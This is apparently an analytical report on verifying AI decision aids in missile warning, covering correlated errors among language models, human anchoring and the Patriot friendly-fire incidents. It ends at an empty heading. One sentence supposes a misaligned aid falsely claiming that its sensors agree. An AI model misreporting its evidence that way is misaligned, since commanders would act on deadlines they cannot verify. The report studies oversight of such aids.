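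In the year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. Both satellites detected infrared, so this was not dual phenomenology, but sunlight could not dazzle both at once. The second satellite was therefore an independent check against that error, though it would not have been one against a fault in software that both shared.

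### How much a second sensor adds

The value of a second sensor depends mostly on how many of its errors it shares with the first. Suppose that each of two sensors has a probability of 0.001 of giving a false alarm on any given day. All the figures here are illustrative, not measurements of real sensors. If the errors are independent, the probability that both give a false alarm on the same day is:

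0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

One sensor would give a false alarm about once every three years, and both would do so on the same day about once every 2,700 years.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's false alarms come from a common-cause failure, meaning one fault or deception that makes both wrong together. The probability of a double false alarm has two parts:

- shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
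- separate causes on the same day: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

The total is about 0.00005, or about once every 54 years, which is roughly fifty times higher than under independence. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. If engineers made each sensor's separate faults ten times rarer, the total would barely change, and adding a third sensor with the same shared weakness would not help much either. Halving the shared part would nearly halve the total.

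The common cause also makes an alarm from two sensors weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and that the sensors never miss one. After an alarm from one sensor, the probability of a real attack is about 0.1 per cent. If a second sensor also raises the alarm, staff who wrongly assume that the two are independent would put the probability at 50 per cent. With the 5 per cent common cause, it is only about 2 per cent.

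Requiring two sensors to agree leaves more real attacks unconfirmed. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of real attacks and they miss independently, both will detect only about 90 per cent, so about 10 per cent will go unconfirmed, twice the share that a single sensor would miss. An enemy could also jam one sensor to prevent confirmation. A commander therefore needs some response to an unconfirmed warning, such as a precautionary step.

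The 5 per cent figure could describe accidents, but an enemy who intends to deceive will look for a way to fool several sensors at once. A plywood launcher might fool a camera but not a radar. With a metal skin and a heater inside, it could fool a camera, a radar and an infrared detector together. Using different sensors helps because each extra physical effect makes the decoy more expensive, but the enemy can choose when to spend the money.

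### Different standards for strategic and theatre warning

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces, set out its warning procedures in a 2011 instruction, SI 534-16. Hayes (2026) studied a redacted copy in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* and cautions that newer rules may have replaced the instruction. It sets different standards for attacks on North America and for attacks on forces in a region, or theatre.

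Strategic warning, which covers North America, has to be "unambiguous" as well as fast. It relies on dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation by two types of sensor that detect different physical signals. STRATCOM grades each type of sensor by how much of a threat area it covers: green for at least 75 per cent, yellow for 25 to 75 and red for less than 25. The grades help staff judge whether a lack of detections is evidence that there is no attack. Hayes is sceptical of the word "unambiguous", because real information is normally degraded and a procedure that assumes otherwise may mislead its users.

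Theatre warning accepts more false reports in return for speed, because shorter-range missiles arrive sooner. STRATCOM calls this "assured" warning. Each message must include the estimated time to impact and the place or area at risk, so recipients may get an impact time that has not yet been confirmed by a second kind of sensor.

That trade makes sense when the warning sends people to a shelter, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a late one could kill them. But according to the instruction Hayes quotes, theatre warnings also support attacks, though they are mainly for such protection. A commander who bombs a launch site because of a false warning cannot undo the strike. The same message can therefore be good enough to send people to a shelter but not to justify an attack.

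In peacetime, the operator at a theatre warning station must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a warning. In a crisis or war, when a mistaken warning could do the most harm, the site commander may reduce this to one. Hayes points out that two-action release differs from the two-person rule. It prevents accidental release, but it doesn't test whether the warning is true, because the same operator looks at the same data both times.

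A station that issues a false report must cancel it at once. A separate missile warning centre also judges whether each event is real and tells theatre users. These corrections help people in shelters, but they may come too late for a commander with six minutes to approve a strike.

The theatre and strategic systems also share infrared satellites and a ground station. Hayes warns that a fault in these shared parts could affect both systems, so a theatre warning that matches a strategic one does not necessarily confirm it independently.

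### China's safeguards

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably does not require dual phenomenology before a nuclear response. China has the equipment for it, with several large radars and infrared satellites. But Chinese researchers have concentrated on combining data from many sensors into one verdict, often with machine learning. This is faster and reduces the effect of noise or failure in any one sensor, but it can leave operators unable to tell which sensor detected what.

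Some Chinese analysts expect AI to help separate real alarms from false ones and so give leaders more time. Richter and Tom think the Chinese military may prefer such technical solutions to rules that would slow its response. They cite a 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was missing a real attack. But China's experts know the danger of false alarms. In 2021 one of them argued against automated nuclear retaliation in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, using the incidents of 1980 and 1983 as evidence.

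The evidence comes from journals, textbooks and official statements, and Richter and Tom say that high confidence is not possible. They found few of the signs they name that would count against their conclusion, such as separate assessments for each type of sensor, or combined verdicts that serve only as advice.

### When one AI model combines the sensors

Two sensors whose data pass through one AI model are a single channel for anyone who sees only the combined output. In the invented case of the coastal missile battery, an infrared camera detects heat from a launch vehicle and a radar detects its raised launcher. The aid reports that both sensors indicate a launch in 12 minutes. The commander cannot tell from this report whether the radar detected a raised launcher or the model misread a crane. A misaligned aid could also falsely claim that the sensors agree.

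On 3 June 1980, an officer in that position would have had only NORAD's processed numbers, with no clear sensor display to compare them with. An AI aid's error would probably also be harder to spot than the random 2s in those numbers, because the aid could send every headquarters the same believable deadline with a plausible explanation. That would make the error more like the simulation of November 1979.

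A commander's staff can keep a second channel by having at least one sensor's readings reach them without passing through the aid. Raw radar signals mean little to most people, so software has to process them, but it can be a simple program that handles one sensor and has no part in recommending action. The display should also show whether each sensor is working and when it last observed the target, because the lack of a radar detection of a raised launcher is evidence against the deadline only if a working radar was covering the target. A second AI model could process the separate feed, though it may make the same errors as the first if both were trained on similar data.

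Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the job of judging whether an attack is under way separate from the job of responding to it. They found little formal study of the question, but nobody they asked disagreed. An AI decision aid that both estimates the time to event and proposes a strike combines the two jobs.

STRATCOM plans to use more AI. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026; not the Hayes who analysed SI 534-16) quotes a 2025 statement by STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, that AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making" with a human still in the loop. The officers of 1979 and 1980 were also in the loop, but they could correct the computer only because they had sensor data that did not come from it.

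### What sensors can reveal about a forecast

All these alarms concerned missiles supposedly already in flight, but the coastal battery's launch is still a forecast. Under SI 534-16, notice that an enemy may be about to start hostilities would probably come from intelligence sources.

A separate sensor can test the observations behind a forecast, but the result may not change the forecast much. Suppose staff are 90 per cent sure that a battery's launcher is raised, and one in five raised launchers fires within the hour. If the battery can fire only with its launcher raised, the chance of a launch within the hour is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent. If a second sensor makes staff 99 per cent sure that the launcher is raised, the chance rises only to 19.8 per cent. Most of the uncertainty is about what the crew will do, which neither sensor measures.

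Sensors are more useful for showing that a deadline is too early, because preparing to fire takes time. Suppose the aid predicts a launch in 12 minutes, but a drone shows the launch vehicle still driving. If the crew needs at least 20 minutes to fire after the vehicle stops, the prediction is wrong. Transmitting the order for the air strike and carrying it out takes 6 minutes, so the commander has at least 20 − 6 = 14 minutes to decide, rather than the 6 implied by the aid's prediction. Each further minute of driving moves the deadline back by another minute.

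This check needs a reliable figure for how quickly the crew can prepare to launch, and it fails if the battery has a second vehicle that the drone has not seen. It also stops working near the end of the preparations, because once the launcher is up and the crew is ready, the shortest possible time to launch is close to zero, and a crew waiting for an order can look the same as one about to fire.

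## Can a second AI model check the first?

A second AI model can catch a mistake that only the aid makes, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. So when two models agree that commanders have six minutes to decide, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Unlike a second sensor, a second model can make its own forecast of when the coastal battery's crew will fire. In the stronger form of the proposal, it works from data that have not passed through the aid, and it does not see the aid's answer. Ordinary software compares the two estimates and alerts the staff if the estimates differ by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 3 minutes, the aid estimates that the battery will fire in 12 minutes, and the second model estimates 16. Subtracting 6 minutes for the strike leaves 6 minutes to decide by the aid's estimate and 10 by the second model's. The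 4-minute difference exceeds the margin, so a person has to find out why the estimates differ.

In the weaker form, the second model only reviews the aid's reasoning. This may expose an arithmetic error, but the reviewer starts from the answer it is supposed to test. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that language models tend to conform to answers they are shown. The same body of research found that a model grading work drifts towards any earlier grade in its instructions, even when told to ignore it, and that models assigned to verify other models often make only superficial checks.

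Letting the models discuss their estimates has a similar drawback. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93 per cent but hardly changed their shared error. The software should therefore compare the estimates the models made before any discussion.

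### Do different models make different mistakes?

Error correlation measures how much two sources tend to err on the same cases and in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors rise and fall exactly together.

A second AI model may repeat the first one's mistakes, even if it comes from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company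 Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Forecasts are closer to the battery problem than multiple-choice questions are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to three older models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and an aid with the same tendency would predict too many launches.

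Some of that correlation comes from chance in the events themselves. If two models each assign a 50 per cent probability to something that then happens, both are wrong by the same amount, even if they reached that figure by different methods. The battery crew's decision adds this kind of chance, and a second forecast cannot remove it.

Newer models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

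Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether a checker from another model family helps. In their system, Alibaba's Qwen models proposed quotations for or against a factual claim, and an auditing model judged what each quotation established without knowing which side it was meant to support. The researchers compared the system's verdicts on 300 claims with those of a single Qwen model. They used a score that is 0 if two sources are wrong together only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same claims. The score was 0.43 with a Qwen auditor and 0.54 with an auditor from Google's Gemma family. The difference was within the margin of uncertainty, and the test found no evidence that an auditor from another family made the system's verdicts more independent.

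When the larger Qwen model and the Gemma model each judged the claims alone, they scored 0.78 and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong. Two Qwen models of different sizes scored only 0.52. All of these models were fairly small and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger ones might behave differently.

None of these studies asked models to estimate when an enemy would act. Fortuna and Bertalanič's study comes closest in one respect, because the models it tested had to produce numbers. Errors correlated at 0.59 between single answers from different models, and at 0.91 between two answers from the same model.

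The correlation between two models can also change with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. In Spiro's forecasting test, older versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. Two models that look independent on one kind of task may therefore not be independent when forecasting launches.

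### What three estimates are worth

Suppose three models estimate that the battery will fire in 11, 12 and 13 minutes. The average is 12, and the narrow spread makes it look precise. Suppose also that, in past alerts, each model's estimates had a typical error (a standard deviation) of 8 minutes. If the errors were independent, averaging three estimates would cut the typical error to 8 ÷ √3 = 4.6 minutes. Correlated errors cancel less. For n models whose errors all have a correlation of r with one another, the average is only as good as the average of a smaller number of independent estimates:

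effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For three models at r = 0.77, the effective number is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2. The typical error of the average is 8 minutes divided by the square root of the effective number.

| Error correlation | Where the figure comes from | Three models are worth | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors, for comparison | 3.0 | 4.6 minutes |
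| 0.24 | Hossain and colleagues, mean across different models | 2.0 | 5.6 minutes |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 6.7 minutes |
| 0.77 | Spiro, three older models | 1.2 | 7.4 minutes |

At a correlation (r) of 0.77, three models are barely better than one. Adding more would not help much, because the effective number of independent models can never exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 1.3.

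The formula assumes that every pair of models has the same correlation. Suppose instead that two of the three are closely related, with a correlation of 0.9, and each has a correlation of 0.1 with the third. The average is 0.37, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.7, but this figure doesn't show that two of the estimates are near copies. If the two related models estimate 12 minutes and the third estimates 25, a majority vote will select 12 minutes.

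Average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. These unanimous errors matter most here because they trigger no alert. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups of models can have the same accuracy and pairwise correlations but different rates of total failure. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2 per cent), while a standard statistical model fitted to their average correlation predicted 2.1 per cent. Seventeen failures are too few to give a precise rate.

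In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Because the models shared errors, their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

Correlation also misses any error that is the same in every alert. If all three models forecast 5 minutes too early every time, the formula would not account for it. The customer could unintentionally cause such a bias by asking every developer to penalise late forecasts more heavily than early ones. The models would then all tend to forecast too early, and they would agree. Staff can measure a constant bias on past alerts and correct for it. When Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this kind of correction, it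 removed the overall bias but not the shared errors on particular questions.

### How shared errors weaken the alert

The proposed check compares two estimates instead of averaging them, so it can only detect errors that the models do not share. Suppose the battery will really fire in 27 minutes and the aid estimates 12, which is 15 minutes too soon. The second model has the same typical error of 8 minutes, and neither model has an overall lean. On average, the second model's error in such a case will be r × 15 minutes:

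- At r = 0.77, it will also be about 11.5 minutes too soon. It will estimate about 15.5 minutes, only 3.5 more than the aid.
- At r = 0.24, it will be about 3.5 minutes too soon. It will estimate about 23.5 minutes, 11.5 more than the aid.

The staff also have to choose a margin. With a typical error of 8 minutes, the 3-minute margin used earlier would trigger an alert in more than half of all cases, even at r = 0.77. A 10-minute margin would give these results if the errors follow a normal distribution:

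| Error correlation | Chance of catching the 15-minute error | Share of all cases that trigger an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.77 | 10% | 7% |

The pair of models that raises fewer alerts does so because its models make the same mistakes, so a low alert rate is not evidence that the deadlines are right. Busy staff might prefer that pair because it alerts them less often.

When the models disagree, a majority vote can discard the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. If a disagreement goes to a person instead, that person can see the minority estimate but still has to work out which estimate to believe.

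### Choosing a checker that errs differently

Combining models reduces errors in some studies. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. The best combination used four of the five models tested. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score more than leaving out any other model, because its forecasts had less in common with those of the other leading models. The sample was small, and the researchers trust their ranking of the models' contributions more than the exact sizes of those contributions.

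Hossain and colleagues found that models of different ability were more independent of each other than models from different companies. Leading models had an error correlation of only 0.07 with small models whose weights anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3 per cent, despite their shared errors. A weak checker may be independent mainly because it makes many mistakes of its own, and each mistake could send a sound deadline to the staff for review.

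In the fact-checking study, pairing unlike models also helped. A second stage improved the larger Qwen model's accuracy most, by 10 percentage points, in the arrangement whose errors overlapped least with that model's own. The auditor in that arrangement was a smaller Qwen model that reached verdicts more readily. The second stage still overturned between 4 and 5 per cent of the verdicts the larger model had got right.

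Asking one model to reason in several ways takes fewer resources, but *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that this did not solve shared errors in competition mathematics. Giving models different evidence looks more promising. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that forecasting agents with separate pieces of evidence avoided herding and made more substantive revisions than agents that all had the same evidence. For the battery, one model could work from drone video and another from intercepted radio messages. A dummy launcher would then directly mislead only one of them, though each would have less information.

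A check can also avoid machine learning. If a missile is already in flight, a short program can divide its distance by its speed to estimate the time to impact. At 90 km and 0.3 km per second, that is 300 seconds, or 5 minutes. If the aid gives 2 minutes, the staff have a clear reason to question it. The program will be wrong if the radar track is wrong or the missile changes speed or direction, but it shares no training data with the aid.

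Ghanem (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026) makes the same argument about software security, saying that fixed-rule programs and mathematical proofs do not share a learned model's blind spots, at least for the faults they cover. Using another kind of learned model may help less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different type of trained grader made correlated errors. For the battery, though, a fixed rule can only set limits, such as the crew's minimum preparation time.

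### Measuring independence on past cases

Since company names are a poor guide, staff have to measure independence for each pair of models. They can calculate the error correlation if they know when each past event happened. Ghanem proposes another measure, the coincident-failure ratio, which compares how often two stages fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent.

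Suppose the aid's estimate was much too short in 20 of 200 past alerts, or 10 per cent. Staff also test the second model by manually shortening the aid's estimate in alerts where it was right, and the model misses 20 per cent of these planted errors. If the two models failed independently, the aid would make an error and the second model would miss it in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent of alerts, or 4 of the 200. Suppose the second model instead missed 12 of the aid's 20 errors, or 6 per cent of alerts. The ratio of actual to expected misses is then 6 ÷ 2 = 3, whereas independent failures would give a ratio of 1.

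Suitable past cases are scarce, because after a successful strike no one can know when the target would have fired. Staff have to rely on exercises and on alerts in which the commander waited. Small samples make the results uncertain. A correlation of 0.24 measured on 50 alerts could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. With 400 alerts, the range narrows to about 0.15 to 0.33.

If there are too few cases, staff could at least use the models' ordinary writing to rule out the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through file-compression software. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Across ten unrelated tests, the least similar pairs of models by this measure had about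 half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. That helps with choosing candidates, but the study did not cover launch forecasts.

Staff need to repeat the measurement after every update to either model. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, so two products may become less independent as both improve. One supplier might also switch to the underlying model that the other already uses.

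The test cases should be new to both models. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude and two Qwen models on 3,000 prediction-market questions. The correlation between the models' squared errors rose from 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024 to 0.62 for events from mid-2025 onwards, most of which were too recent for the models to have learned the outcome. The Claude models accounted for most of the rise, because they converged on similar cautious forecasts. A new crisis is more like the later events, so tests on familiar cases could make two models look more independent than they will be in a real crisis.

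### How people respond to several AI advisers

Agreement among models also affects the person who has to decide. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments with 348 people in Japan, 260 of whom took part in a comparison of one, three and five AI advisers. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. Each participant answered alone, saw advice from AI advisers that were each right 70 per cent of the time, and then answered again.

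In two of the three tasks, accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy in the income task was 73.7 per cent with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one, and median accuracy in the dating task was 68 per cent with three and 64 per cent with one. The reoffending task showed no reliable difference between three advisers and one. Five advisers were not reliably better than one in any task.

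Unanimous advice made people give up correct answers. The table shows how often participants in the three-adviser group kept a correct first answer when most or all of the advisers were wrong:

| Task | All three advisers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity also helped when the advisers were right. In the income task, participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 90 per cent of the time if all three advisers gave it, and 46 per cent of the time if only two did. With five advisers, people's accuracy improved when the advisers split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion.

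The advisers in this experiment were simple statistical models, chosen to give varied predictions, and the participants faced no missile threat. Automation bias could make unanimous advice more persuasive to a commander with six minutes to decide. If three models with highly correlated errors all put the launch at 12 minutes, the commander would feel the pressure of three opinions but have little more evidence than one model would provide.

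Breaking the advice into parts may not solve this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested displays that showed an AI's conclusions from each type of data separately. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and in about two-thirds of those cases the AI had been right. The more detailed displays changed how often people followed correct advice, but did not measurably improve their ability to reject wrong advice. More simply, the commander's display could count closely related models as one adviser and show, next to the deadline, any estimate that differs widely from the aid's.

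## Can human analysts check the claim in the time they have?

A human analyst can check a stated deadline within a few minutes if the source data are already at hand and the analyst estimates the deadline before seeing the AI system's answer. Analysts who see that answer first tend to shift their own estimates towards it, and a countdown makes them shift further. The value of the check therefore depends on the analyst's skill and on what staff ask and when they ask it.

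In the case of the coastal battery, staff could give an analyst the drone video, the intercepted radio messages and the record of how long such crews usually take to prepare, and ask, "How soon could this battery fire?" Or they could show the analyst the alert and ask, "Do you agree that the battery will fire in 12 minutes?" The analyst has to build an estimate to answer the first question, but can answer the second just by looking for a reason to object, and may not find one in the time available.

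### How an estimate loses its independence

Suppose the analyst, working alone, would expect a launch in 24 minutes, 12 minutes later than the aid's estimate. With the 10-minute margin used earlier to compare two AI models, that difference would alert the staff. But if the analyst saw the aid's figure first and moved halfway towards it, their estimate would be 18 minutes. The difference would then be only 6 minutes, too small to trigger an alert.

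Psychologists call this pull towards a number already seen anchoring. Its effect on error correlation is easy to work out if the analyst's own errors are as large as the aid's and unrelated to them. When the analyst's final estimate gives a weight of w to the aid's figure and 1 − w to the analyst's own, the correlation between its error and the aid's error is:

r = w ÷ √(w² + (1 − w)²)

The correlation rises from 0 when a person gives the aid's figure no weight to 0.71 when they weight it equally with their own. That is close to the 0.77 that Spiro found between older AI models forecasting world events. A person whose judgement was entirely separate therefore becomes almost as poor a check as a second model once they move halfway towards the aid's figure.

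An analyst who moves halfway toward the AI system's figure can still improve the estimate. If the analyst and the system each have a typical error of 8 minutes and their errors are unrelated, the average of their figures has a typical error of about 5.7 minutes. A commander may well want that average, but staff should record the analyst's own figure first, because the average hides the disagreement the check is meant to find.

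Even an analyst who has not seen the aid's answer is not fully independent of it. The analyst and the aid may both rely on the same mistaken intelligence about how quickly crews prepare, or on the same video of a dummy launcher. And if staff ask about a battery only after the aid has raised an alert, the analyst knows from the request that the aid has predicted a launch soon.

### Two friendly aircraft, eleven days apart

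During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down a British aircraft and then an American one. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, counts 11 Patriot engagements in that war, including these two. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

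On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The crew had a one-minute deadline to act only because a Tornado on its way home had been mislabeled as a missile aimed at the radar.

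The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's transponder did not answer coded "friend or foe" signals as it should have. The inquiry concluded that it had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used, though a power failure might have prevented a reply to that as well.

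The crew also had little outside information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry judged that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed. According to FlightGlobal, the crew were also monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time.

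If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

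After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before each launch.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier when a Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile. The headquarters that coordinated the batteries also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile coming towards it. Patriot missiles then destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports had made everyone "increasingly confident".

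Accounts of the cause differ. According to Central Command, the operators mistook the jet for a missile, and the headquarters ordered the launch. Hawley writes that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the officer in charge at the headquarters ordered the batteries only to bring their launchers to ready. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher would fire at once. There was no missile where the track had been, and the interceptor's seeker detected the jet instead.

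On either account, the standby rule gave the officers a moment to reconsider but no new evidence. The headquarters relied on reports from two batteries that used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was worth little more than agreement between two copies of one AI model. On Hawley's account, the rule also meant that an order the officer intended as "prepare" had the effect of "fire".

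The Air Force then took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve every launch. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to give that approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the war did not test the rule.

The weaknesses were not new. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing acknowledging that earlier exercises had identified too few friendly aircraft. The briefing urged the Army to avoid leaving batteries to operate alone. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory board later blamed excessive autonomy, poor identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with that of other sensors.

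### Reliance under time pressure

An experiment with medical experts comes closer to estimating a time, because the participants had to produce a number. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they estimated again, this time with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

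The researchers scored reliance from 0 (the expert kept the earlier estimate) to 1 (the expert adopted the AI's figure). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. If those scores were the weights in the formula above, the countdown would raise the error correlation from 0.68 to 0.76.

The AI's help made the estimates more accurate on average. With the countdown, the typical error fell from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points. But the results were worse near the 25 per cent level that one type of genetic test requires. When experts followed the AI across that level, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times, out of 560 estimates.

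There were 19 changes from right to wrong with the countdown and 19 without it. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The number of cases is small, and the researchers did not test that difference for statistical significance.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an analyst's confidence in a confirmed deadline is poor evidence that they checked it.

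Soldiers may resist bad advice better than civilians do. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answers.

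In the easier rounds, where the picture contained everything needed to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets switched in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

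The two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Those figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include cases where the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Telling analysts about an aid's good record could therefore make them less likely to notice when it is wrong. The study cannot show how much of the cadets' advantage came from their training, and none of them had to protect a ship.

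Rejecting the machine's output can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result.

On harder questions, people seem to gain more from accepting good advice than from catching bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online saw an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's suggestion was right. Where the suggestion was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

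### Do two people catch more than one?

Two analysts who each miss a fifth of false deadlines would together miss only 4 per cent if their errors were independent. If both defer to what the same screen shows, they will miss the same deadlines, and the pair will still miss a fifth.

Research on flight crews suggests that the second outcome is a real danger. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation failed to flag, and as likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Teaching participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing unflagged problems. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), a follow-up by the same group, found that the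 bias persisted in crews of professional pilots and that neither training nor on-screen reminders to verify reduced it.

The Patriot crews of April 2003 had a similar weakness across three sites. Adding analysts helps if they look at different evidence and write down their estimates before they talk, but a second analyst looking at the aid's display adds much less.

### What people say about review in practice

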